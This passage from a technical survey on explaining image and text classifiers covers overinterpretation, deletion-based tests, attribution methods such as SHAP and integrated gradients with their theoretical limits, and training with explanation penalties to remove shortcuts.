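Sufficient subsets can also be disturbingly small. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the method to image classifiers in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They use "overinterpretation" for cases in which a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to people.

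Their first tests used CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes such as birds and ships. For each test image, they used backward selection to keep the 5% of pixels that best preserved the network's prediction, and set the rest to zero. Three networks trained on ordinary images classified these fragments with 92% to 95% accuracy, within half a percentage point of their accuracy on full images. With a random 5% of pixels, accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. Four people who tried to classify selected fragments averaged 19% accuracy, whereas people classify the full images with about 94% accuracy.

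The networks' confidence was higher on the fragments than on the originals, by 0.01 to 0.04 on average, so the fragments had a negative sufficiency score in ERASER's terms. By that measure they would be excellent rationales, though nobody could use them to judge whether a prediction was reasonable.

On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, one network needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. Ordinary backward selection would have taken about four billion runs of the network per subset, so the researchers used gradients to choose 100 pixels to mask at each step. The remaining pixels were often near the edges of the image. For a traffic light they were sky, and for a pizza they included the shape of the plate and the table behind it.

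These results suggest shortcuts, but they do not show that the networks do not use the pizza. Backward selection searches for pixels that preserve the prediction, so high accuracy on the fragments is largely a product of the search. It is surprising, though, that such small, meaningless fragments exist at all. In the three-feature example, A was sufficient, but the model still used B and C. A network could likewise reach the same answer from the sky, the traffic light, or both.

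One network had 95% accuracy on the image fragments selected for it, but a second network of the same design, trained on the same images from a different random start, had only 26% accuracy on those fragments. Carter and colleagues conclude that the training data allow many different rules. The fragments also tended to be smaller when the classifier was wrong, even though its confidence was lower. This suggests that the fragments reflect something about its behaviour on ordinary images.

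### Why deletion creates unnatural inputs

All these tests depend on how a model behaves when most of its input is missing. Ordinary training data contains no photographs with 95% of the pixels set to zero, and few reviews made up of two disconnected words. Such inputs are out-of-distribution, so the model's output may partly reflect how unusual they are.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with BERT's mask symbol and compares the two outputs. The training examples never included the mask symbol alone, so the model never learned how to classify it. Its output for the mask symbol depends largely on its random starting values and other technical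 choices, and so does the word's importance score.

Hase and colleagues accept that the score is still a fact about the trained network, since replacing the word did change the output. But they object that people expect an explanation to describe what a model has learned from data, not an accident of its starting values.

Researchers have proposed several remedies, the simplest of which is to choose a less disruptive way of removing words. Hase and colleagues compared five methods by deleting random words and measuring how much accuracy fell. The two best were BERT's mask symbol and a setting that prevents the network from attending to the removed words. Replacing words with vectors of zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than the mask symbol did.

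A more effective remedy is to train the model on reduced inputs as well. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training example with the same label and 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on full inputs by 0.7 percentage points on average and raised accuracy on reduced inputs by up to 23 points.

It also changed how good the rationales looked. On pairs of sentences like the one about the dog on the track, the best rationales a search could find had a sufficiency of −0.02 for ordinary models and 0.14 for the prepared ones. On a set of yes-or-no questions about encyclopedia passages, the best comprehensiveness fell from 0.73 to 0.48. Sufficiency changed much less on the other collections of texts. Some rationales for ordinary models therefore look good partly because the model is unfamiliar with gaps, which makes it easier to find a fragment that pushes the model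 to an extreme. The remedy has to come before or during training, so it cannot help someone explain a model that already exists.

Carter and colleagues tried a milder version on their image classifiers, randomly setting 20% of the pixels to zero during both training and testing. The sufficient subsets became larger. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 percentage points on normal images but rose by 5 to 6 points on images with blur, noise and similar damage. The larger subsets may mean that the networks used more of each image, or that missing pixels disrupted their predictions less. The improvement on damaged images supports the first reading but doesn't exclude the second. Averaging the outputs of several networks also enlarged the subsets, even though none of those networks had trained with missing pixels.

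### Retraining on what remains

Another reply is to train a new model on the reduced inputs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels. These networks had 92% to 95% accuracy on fragments of test images, compared with 50% to 54% for networks trained and tested on random fragments. Carter and colleagues concluded that the selected fragments contain real statistical patterns that carry over to new images.

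*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies a flaw in tests that retrain a model in this way. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and an explanation method correctly marks the object. Removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the left for one class and on the right for the other, so a new network can learn to classify the images from the position of the hole.

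Rong and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information. I(a; b) measures how much a reveals about b, and I(a; b | c) measures how much it reveals to someone who already knows c. If C is the class, M is the pattern of removed pixels and x′ is the image after removal, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is what the new network can learn about the class. The first term on the right is the information in the visible pixels once the pattern is known, which is what a fair test should measure. The second is the information in the pattern itself. The third offsets the second, but it is zero if the pattern can be recovered from the image, for example when all the removed pixels have the same recognisable colour.

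The leak can be very large. On CIFAR-10, a network given only the patterns produced by an attribution method, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the same kind of network given full images.

This weakens the retraining evidence for overinterpretation. Carter and colleagues selected pixels according to the original network's predicted class, to avoid revealing the true class. But those predictions were correct more than 92% of the time, so the positions of the selected pixels could still reveal the class, much as the number of selected words does in the counting example. They also found that fragments selected for one network design worked equally well for training another. Either a real pattern in the pixels or a leak through their positions would produce that result. Rong and colleagues tested attribution methods, not sufficient subsets, so the size of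 any leak in the fragments is unknown.

Retraining has a second limitation, even without a leak. It shows what information the remaining input contains, but the original model may never have used that information. When Carter and colleagues gave full images to the networks trained on fragments, accuracy fell to between 21% and 42%, and they acknowledge that these networks may rely on different features from the originals. In *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report overinterpretation in tasks such as code search. BERT kept more than 90% of its performance with 80% of the text masked, but they had trained it on masked text, so the same caution applies.

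To reduce the leak, Rong and colleagues fill each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the removed area harder to recognise. They ranked attribution methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was about zero with a fixed fill colour and 0.61 with the new method. The new method also made retraining largely unnecessary, since rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.94.

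*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) goes further and removes parts of each image in patterns that do not depend on the image or its class, in both training and testing. I(C; M) is then exactly zero, and the model has been trained on images reduced in the same way. This works for testing importance scores, but it cannot be applied directly to a rationale, because which words or pixels a rationale keeps depends on the input.

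## Do explanations that score every input feature show full input use?

Highlights and sufficient input subsets cover only part of the input, but many post-hoc methods, including gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP, score every feature. A full set of scores may still not show how a model uses a feature, or even whether it does.

### How the scores are computed

The gradient score of feature i is ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which the model's output f changes as that feature changes, measured at the actual input x.

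Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which also need a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of all features, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

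SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in a set S are known, and let M be the number of features. Then

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The factorials make φ_i the average change that feature i causes when the features join one at a time, over all possible orders.

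The earlier example with two words of praise (A and B) and a complaint (C) shows how the methods differ. The model's confidence is the logistic function of 4A + 4B − 3C − 1. All three features are present, and the baseline is the fully masked input.

| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.071 | 0.071 | −0.053 | 0.088 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.570 | 0.570 | −0.428 | 0.713 |
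| SHAP | 0.477 | 0.477 | −0.240 | 0.713 |

All three methods get the signs right, and they give scores to B and C, which the search for sufficient subsets left out. The gradients are small because the confidence is already 0.982 and can hardly rise. The other two methods are "complete", meaning their scores add up (apart from rounding) to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, here 0.982 − 0.269. They still give the complaint different scores. Integrated gradients introduces all the features gradually and together, while SHAP introduces them whole and one at a time, and nothing in the model makes either procedure the correct one.

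In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### What a score of zero means

If a model's output does not depend on a feature, that feature's gradient and integrated gradient are zero, but the output can still depend on a feature when both are zero.

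Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would lower the output to 0. A zero gradient therefore only means that very small changes have almost no effect. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 correctly give x a score of 1.

But integrated gradients can also give zero to a feature that matters. In another example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a model returns the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is 0 for both, and the actual values are 1 and 3. The first number is smaller all along the line between the baseline and the actual values, so it gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. Yet setting the second number alone to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. SHAP gives each number ½, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the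 two answers somewhat subjective.

SHAP can also give a score of zero to a word that affects the prediction. Suppose a classifier reads the phrase *not bad* and gives a probability of a positive review of 0.5 when both words are masked, 0.1 when only *not* is visible, 0.2 when only *bad* is visible and 0.6 when both are visible. Adding *not* lowers the probability by 0.4 when *bad* is masked and raises it by 0.4 when *bad* is visible. SHAP averages the two changes, so *not* gets a score of zero. But masking *not* in the full phrase would lower the probability from 0.6 to 0.2 and reverse the prediction. The effect of each word depends on whether the other is visible, and a single score per word can't show that.

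Even a non-zero SHAP score does not always prove that a model uses a feature. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features, S, so a feature can receive a score because it carries information about another. Suppose two features are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns the first. When both are 1, this definition gives each feature a score of 0.25, even though the model ignores the second. Lundberg and Lee often treat the features as independent to make the computation practical, and the scores are then 0.5 and 0.

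### Randomisation tests of saliency maps

Any score that is supposed to explain a model should change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, checked whether this was true of saliency maps, another name for attribution maps. They ran two tests:

- In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps with the originals.
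- In the data test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using the network's last convolutional layer, both passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed in the parameter test, even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

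Integrated gradients gave mixed results. In one example, the shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, partly because the formula multiplies the gradients by x − x′, so the image shows through even when the gradients are noise. But the signs of the scores became random. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost immediately, whereas the absolute values remained similar.

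Later work questioned how much these tests prove. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, a 2022 paper discussed below, cites an early reply arguing that integrated gradients pass if one keeps the scores' signs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, the maps of a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. The researchers therefore put two objects in each picture and trained separate networks to identify one or the other. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, and its maps highlighted the object that determined the label.

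Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that the parameter test ranked methods very differently from a deletion test. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation did clearly better on this measure than plain gradients and integrated gradients. They give two reasons for the conflict:

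- Noisy maps do well in the parameter test. The similarity index depends on the covariance between two maps, and two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero. A method can thus improve its result by being less informative.
- Randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no change above them can make the network respond to it, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both times.

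Binder and colleagues conclude that the parameter test can show whether a map depends on the weights, but should not be used to rank methods that pass. They concede that blurring also creates unnatural images, so the deletion test is imperfect too. Researchers still use the parameter test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, uses it to check a new image classifier. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on every weight and still give zero to a feature that matters.

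### Opposite behaviour with the same score

The misleading zeros above come from examples chosen to produce them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such cases exist around almost any input. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The attribution method is complete, in the sense that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline.
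- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood.

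Integrated gradients and SHAP, in the version that assumes independence, meet the first two conditions. The proof can be illustrated with a loan model that has one feature, an applicant's income t, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and this applicant's income is 1. Let d be the distance between t and ½. Here are four possible models:

| Model's output | Output at t = 0 | Output at t = 1 | Score for income | Effect of a slightly higher income |
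|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Output rises |
| 1 − d | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Output falls |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | None |
| d if t is above ½, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Output rises |

When a model has a single feature, every complete method must give that feature a score equal to the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The first two models therefore receive the same score, although a higher income helps the applicant in one and hurts the applicant in the other. The first and last models are identical at incomes above ½, yet their scores differ. Adding separate functions of other features would not change the score for income, because the method is linear.

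Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both. So no rule for inferring a model's local behaviour from these scores alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing. A rule that detects an effect at least 80% of the time in every model that has it must also wrongly report the effect at least 80% of the time in some models that don't.

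This is a worst-case result, and trained models might rarely resemble the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study averages over very simple models, such as ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the score has the opposite sign from the gradient in 29% to 31% of these models if the baseline has a mean of zero and a mean square between ½ and 1. Their statement of the result omits the condition on the mean, but the proof relies on it, and the rate can be much lower without it.

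Their experiments are better evidence about practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data (such as credit approval and the origin of wines) and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to find its true effect. They then checked if the attribution scores predicted whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

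SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the image data. The choice of baseline also affected the results for integrated gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know the right baseline in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

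These results show that people should not use SHAP or integrated gradients to predict the effect of a small change. Both methods compare an input with a baseline that may be far from it, so the results do not show that the methods miscalculate. The image result covers only single pixels treated as features, while people usually look at a saliency map for regions. The theorem also does not apply directly to a word that is either present or absent. If there are no interactions, such a word's score is exactly the effect of removing it, but the score can differ from that effect when words interact, as in *not bad*.

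### Rankings across equally good models

The theorem concerns the scores of one trained model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether a single ranking of features can hold for every model that someone might get by training again. They start from each feature's overall importance in a model, such as its average absolute SHAP value, and define three properties:

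- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP scores.

The proof assumes the Rashomon property, meaning that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model gives j higher importance and another gives k higher importance. Suppose a ranking were faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must rank one feature above the other, say j above k. Because it is stable, it must also rank j above k for the model that gives k higher importance. But to be faithful to that model, it must rank k above j, which is a contradiction.

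If *Steven* and *Spielberg* always appear together in a set of film reviews, one classifier could give *Spielberg* a weight of 3 and *Steven* a weight of 0, while another could do the reverse. Their predictions on these reviews would be identical, so accuracy couldn't be used to choose between them, but the correct ranking of the two words would differ. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

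The proof is correct, but it assumes the Rashomon property, which correlation alone does not guarantee. One of two correlated features may be the better predictor and rank higher in every good model. Caraker and colleagues derive the property for interchangeable features, meaning that swapping them would not change the expected loss, and for training methods with no built-in preference between them. It is less clear whether the property holds in their own example of income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated but not obviously interchangeable.

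"Faithful" also has a weaker meaning here than in Jacovi and Goldberg's work. It requires only agreement with the importance scores, whether or not those scores describe the model's computation well. Caraker and colleagues misdescribe an earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem is about what people can infer from the scores.

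Their remedy is to give up on ranking every pair of features. They average the importance scores of at least 25 separately trained models, which gives interchangeable features roughly equal scores and reduces reversals to below 1%. In the film example, the average weight of each name would be 1.5. This sensibly summarizes what such classifiers tend to use, but it describes neither of the two. The first ignores *Steven*, while the second would give a more positive score to a review that mentions Steven Seagal. Someone who wants to know what one deployed model uses should examine that model, giving up stability rather than the full ranking.

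### When to query the model directly

Attribution can still answer some narrower questions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether an output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, though a user may not know how small the change must be. In a model without interactions between features, SHAP gives each feature's exact contribution relative to the baseline. For other models, SHAP and integrated gradients divide the difference between two outputs among the features according to a stated rule, which can be useful if the user knows the rule and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices.

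Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing a feature and rerunning the model to see how the change affects its output. Deleting *Spielberg* from the toy classifier's review was a test of this kind.

For a feature with a continuous range of values, they propose sampling values at random. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least ε within a range δ. According to their formula, n queries succeed with probability

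1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance of detecting the effect. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for a 90% chance.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. Its reference standard for whether a piece of information influenced an answer is running the model again without that information. For a user's suggestion, one extra run reproduced the verdict of four runs with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the extra run was one of the four.

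The method has practical limits. A user's suggestion is easy to remove, but removing a system prompt or the result of an earlier step may change the task itself. Deleting words can also create unnatural inputs, as it does in the tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Replacing *Spielberg* with another name may therefore be a better test than leaving a gap. Removing one item at a time can also miss repeated evidence, because if either of two words is enough for a prediction, deleting only one won't change it.

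Testing every combination of the 17 words in the invented film review would take 131,072 runs, which is possible for a small classifier but not for a long document and a large model. Attribution takes much less compute, so it is most useful for choosing which features to test first, as long as nobody treats a low score as proof that a feature can be skipped.

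## How is human guidance built into training?

Attribution scores can also serve as a training signal. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, give the general form of the loss:

L(θ) = L_cls(θ) + λ L_expl(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_cls for the ordinary classification loss. The explanation loss L_expl measures how far the model's attribution scores are from a human rationale, for example by the average absolute difference. The number λ sets the weight of the explanation loss, and at λ = 0 the rationales have no effect on training.

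Training requires inputs, labels and rationales, but the finished model requires only the input. The attribution method must be differentiable, so that training can use the effect of each parameter on the scores. It must also be fast, because the scores have to be recomputed as the parameters change. On small digit images, Ross and colleagues needed about 0.00005 seconds for a gradient explanation and 1.5 seconds for a LIME explanation.

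With a fixed λ, training may leave the explanation loss high if lowering it would make the classifications much worse. Ferreira and colleagues also use a stricter version that minimises L_cls while keeping L_expl below a bound b.

### The gradient penalty, term by term

Ross and colleagues record the human guidance in a table A. The entry A_nd is 1 if feature d is irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. Their loss is

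L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the classification loss. The model gives class k a probability of ŷ_nk, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so this term depends only on the probability of the correct class. The last term penalises large parameters, a common way to keep a model smooth.

The middle term is the explanation loss:

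1. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities of all the classes.
2. Find the slope of this sum with respect to one input feature.
3. Multiply the slope by A_nd, which gives zero unless someone marked the feature as irrelevant.
4. Square the result, so that positive and negative slopes count equally and large slopes count most.
5. Add the squares over all features and examples, and multiply by λ₁.

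In the toy film review classifier, let p be the probability of a positive label and w the weight of a word. The slope of log p is w(1 − p) and the slope of log(1 − p) is −wp, so their sum is w(1 − 2p). For *Spielberg*, the word the annotator marked, w is 3 and p is 0.93, so the summed slope is −2.6 and the penalty is 6.7. If the annotator had marked *superb* instead, the penalty would have been 0.07.

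If λ₁ is 1 and we ignore the last term, the loss for the review is 0.07 + 6.7, or about 6.8. Setting the weight of *Spielberg* to zero removes the penalty of 6.7 but raises the classification loss from 0.07 to 0.91, so the total falls to 0.91. Training can reduce the loss further by raising the weights of the other words.

When there are only two classes, the two slopes in the formula cancel at p = 0.5, so the penalty is zero however large the weight is. The penalty is therefore weakest for borderline reviews, where a shortcut can most easily change the label. Ross and colleagues chose to sum over classes because it gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class.

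They could instead have rewarded large gradients on relevant features, but a model can rely heavily on a feature and still have a small gradient there. In the earlier example with two words of praise and a complaint, each word of praise had a gradient of only 0.071 because the model was already 98% confident. Increasing that gradient would make the model less certain of a correct answer. Also, the right gradient for an irrelevant feature is zero, but nobody knows how large it should be for a relevant one.

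This choice also makes incomplete guidance less harmful. If an annotator marks only *Spielberg* as irrelevant, the model can still use *care*, which the human highlights left out. If someone instead marks every unhighlighted word as irrelevant, the penalty discourages the model from using *care* as well.

Choosing λ₁ is harder than choosing most training settings. The usual method picks the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut as the training data, this favours a model that uses the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are roughly equal. In their tests, a λ₁ ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a much larger one made the classification loss negligible and the model no better than guessing.

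### Tests of the penalty

The best-known test uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A small network trained on the ordinary images had a test accuracy of 96%. Ross and colleagues then made Decoy MNIST by adding a grey patch of 4 × 4 pixels to a random corner of each image. Each digit y had its own patch shade, 255 − 25y, in the training images, but the shade was random in the test images. Accuracy reached 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary MNIST.

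They obtained a similar result with a table of 100 examples that joined four measurements of iris flowers to 30 measurements of breast tumours. Either set could predict the label. Accuracy averaged 92%, but fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. With the penalty on the flower measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

These results show that the penalty can remove a known shortcut. But the researchers had planted both shortcuts, so their annotations were exact and covered every training example.

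In a third test, annotations determined which of two rules a network learned when both fit the labels. The data were images of 5 × 5 coloured pixels. In one class, the four corners always had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row always had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. When the researchers penalised gradients in the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every small batch of training images included annotated ones. At intermediate penalty strengths, the network often used a mixture of both rules.

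Guidance also reduced the amount of data needed. With a penalty on everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without guidance. However, penalising only the corners slowed learning when data were scarce, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

Ross and colleagues also propose a search for alternative models that needs no annotations. They train a model, mark the features with the largest gradients in each example, and train a second model with a penalty on those features. They then mark the second model's most important features too, and repeat. On the coloured pixels, the first model used one of the two rules, the second used the other, and the third did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, the second model recovered normal accuracy, but later models sometimes used the patch again. On online posts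 about atheism and Christianity, test accuracy was unstable.

The search only postpones the need for human knowledge. Several models may be equally accurate on the available data, and someone has to judge which one bases its predictions on good reasons.

### What a slope leaves unconstrained

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change at one point, so it can miss a shortcut that depends on a larger change. Let x be 1 if a review contains *Spielberg* and 0 if it doesn't. The toy classifier adds 3x to its sum. Suppose a neural network adds 3(3x² − 2x³) instead. This is still 3 when the name is present and 0 when it is absent, so every prediction is the same. But the slope is 18x(1 − x), which is zero in both cases, so the penalty is zero even though the name still adds 3 to the sum.

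A network could do the same with the ten shades in Decoy MNIST, changing its output only at values between them. The recovery in test accuracy suggests that training did not produce such a network, but the loss does not rule one out.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, show a milder case in which a model classifies points on a plane and should use only their horizontal position. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was vertical near the training points but curved elsewhere, so vertical position still affected some predictions. Strongly penalizing large parameters straightened the boundary. To support this, they prove that, for a family of smooth functions, zero slopes along an irrelevant feature at the training points prevent dependence on that feature elsewhere only if the function is very smooth. But requiring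 smoothness also limits how the model uses relevant features, so it can prevent the model from learning the intended rule.

An alternative is to train the model to give the right answer even when the features marked as irrelevant are changed. For each training example, the training objective includes the largest classification loss that any change to those features, up to a chosen size, can cause. One version searches for the worst change. Another calculates an interval that is certain to contain the model's output for every permitted change, but it works well only for small networks.

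This approach is weaker when many features are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues consider a simpler version that adds random noise to the marked features. Suppose each of D irrelevant features predicts the target exactly in training, and one relevant feature predicts it with a noise variance of 1/K. The trained linear model gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10 and D = 90, that weight is only 0.1, because the added noise largely averages out across the 90 irrelevant features, leaving their combined signal very informative.

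In a harder version of Decoy MNIST, the decoy filled half of each image and swapped sides with the digit at random. Average accuracy was 15% with ordinary training, 73% with the gradient penalty, 68% with training on the worst input changes found by a search, and 97% with the penalty and the search combined. On its own, the gradient penalty weakened the influence of both the decoy and the digit, while training on changed inputs kept the digit's influence but did not fully suppress the decoy.

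*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) extends the gradient penalty to the largest slope in a region around each example, where only the marked features vary. If no slope in the region exceeds δ, moving a distance r within it can change the output by at most δr. In the *Spielberg* example, a region that reached x = 0.5 would include a slope of 4.5.

Finding the exact maximum is too slow, so Ghitu and colleagues tried random sampling, a gradient-based search and a calculated upper bound. The table gives the accuracy for the worst-performing group of images in each of three datasets. In the skin images, coloured patches appear beside many harmless lesions, and the leaf images are the sugar beet data in which the background revealed the disease.

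| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Skin lesions | Sugar beet leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 52% | 53% |
| Penalty at the example only | 85% | 63% | 65% |
| Region, random sampling | 89% | 78% | 66% |
| Region, gradient-based search | 90% | 67% | 79% |
| Region, upper bound | 95% | 72% | 82% |

Looking beyond the example helped in every comparison, but some leaf results varied greatly between runs, and no version was best on all three datasets. The upper-bound version kept its accuracy on Decoy MNIST when most of the masks were missing, but it was not tested on the larger image and language models.

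Widening the region doesn't stop a model from using an irrelevant feature that nobody marked. If reviews of Spielberg's films often mention *Jaws*, a model can become insensitive to the director's name and use the film's title instead.

### Other places to apply guidance

Researchers have also tried to guide attention, predictions on altered inputs, and concepts inside the model. The routes require different knowledge:

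| Route | What a person must know in advance | What training constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Which features are irrelevant in each example | The output's slope at or near the example |
| Attention supervision | Which features are relevant | How an attention layer divides its weights |
| Joint prediction | Which features people would highlight | A second output that predicts the highlights |
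| Altered inputs | What to remove or change without changing the label | Predictions on the altered examples |
| Concept penalty | Which examples contain the unwanted concept | The output's slope along an internal direction |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | What the unwanted concept is and how to recognise it | Which internal directions are available during training |

Ferreira and colleagues supervise attention by training the model's top attention layer to match a target that divides a total weight of one equally among the highlighted words. In the invented film review, the target is one third each for *witty*, *superb* and *moving*, and zero for the other 14 words. Giving *care* the same zero as *Spielberg* is right only if the highlights are complete, which they usually aren't. Maps of where people looked or drew can replace the highlights as targets.

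Attention supervision also doesn't guarantee that a model ignores the words that aren't highlighted. Earlier layers mix information between words before the text reaches the top layer. The representation of *witty* may already contain information about *Spielberg*, so a model could attend only to highlighted words and still use the name.

In joint prediction, one network produces both a label and a set of highlights, and training penalises errors in each. This can be useful because the shared layers have to represent what people consider relevant. But nothing in the combined loss requires the two outputs to depend on the same information, so a model could predict the highlights perfectly and still base the label on *Spielberg*.

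In a select-then-predict model, a selector chooses words from the input and the classifier receives only those words. The selector can be trained on human highlights. This design limits the classifier's input much more strictly than attention supervision does, but the selector can still encode a prediction in its choice of words.

### Training on altered inputs

Zaidan and colleagues' contrast copies (2007) and the corrected copies in Teso and Kersting's procedure both guide a model through additional examples. This guidance uses no attribution method, so it doesn't depend on whether attribution scores are faithful. The model has to give suitable predictions when actual features change.

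Dembinsky and colleagues compared this route with attribution penalties, using objectives from VisFIS, an earlier method. They placed pictures of clothing on photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that matched the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. The human rationale was the outline of the clothing. One method trained the network on additional images showing only the clothing, while two others penalised attributions that did not match the outline.

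When the shortcut no longer predicted the label, training on the clothing alone improved average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points, compared with at most 1.6 points for the attribution penalties. It worked best for the square and for backgrounds strongly associated with the label. It helped less with the colour cast, because isolating the clothing does not remove its tint.

The figures are somewhat optimistic for every method because the researchers chose the guidance strength that gave the best accuracy on the same kind of test. Even so, the comparison suggests that changing the evidence corrects a model more directly than changing its attribution scores, as long as the shortcut can be separated from the object.

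Separating them in text can be hard because deleting a word may leave an unnatural sentence, and replacing it requires a suitable substitute. Ross and colleagues preferred a gradient penalty partly because it doesn't require rules for altering inputs.

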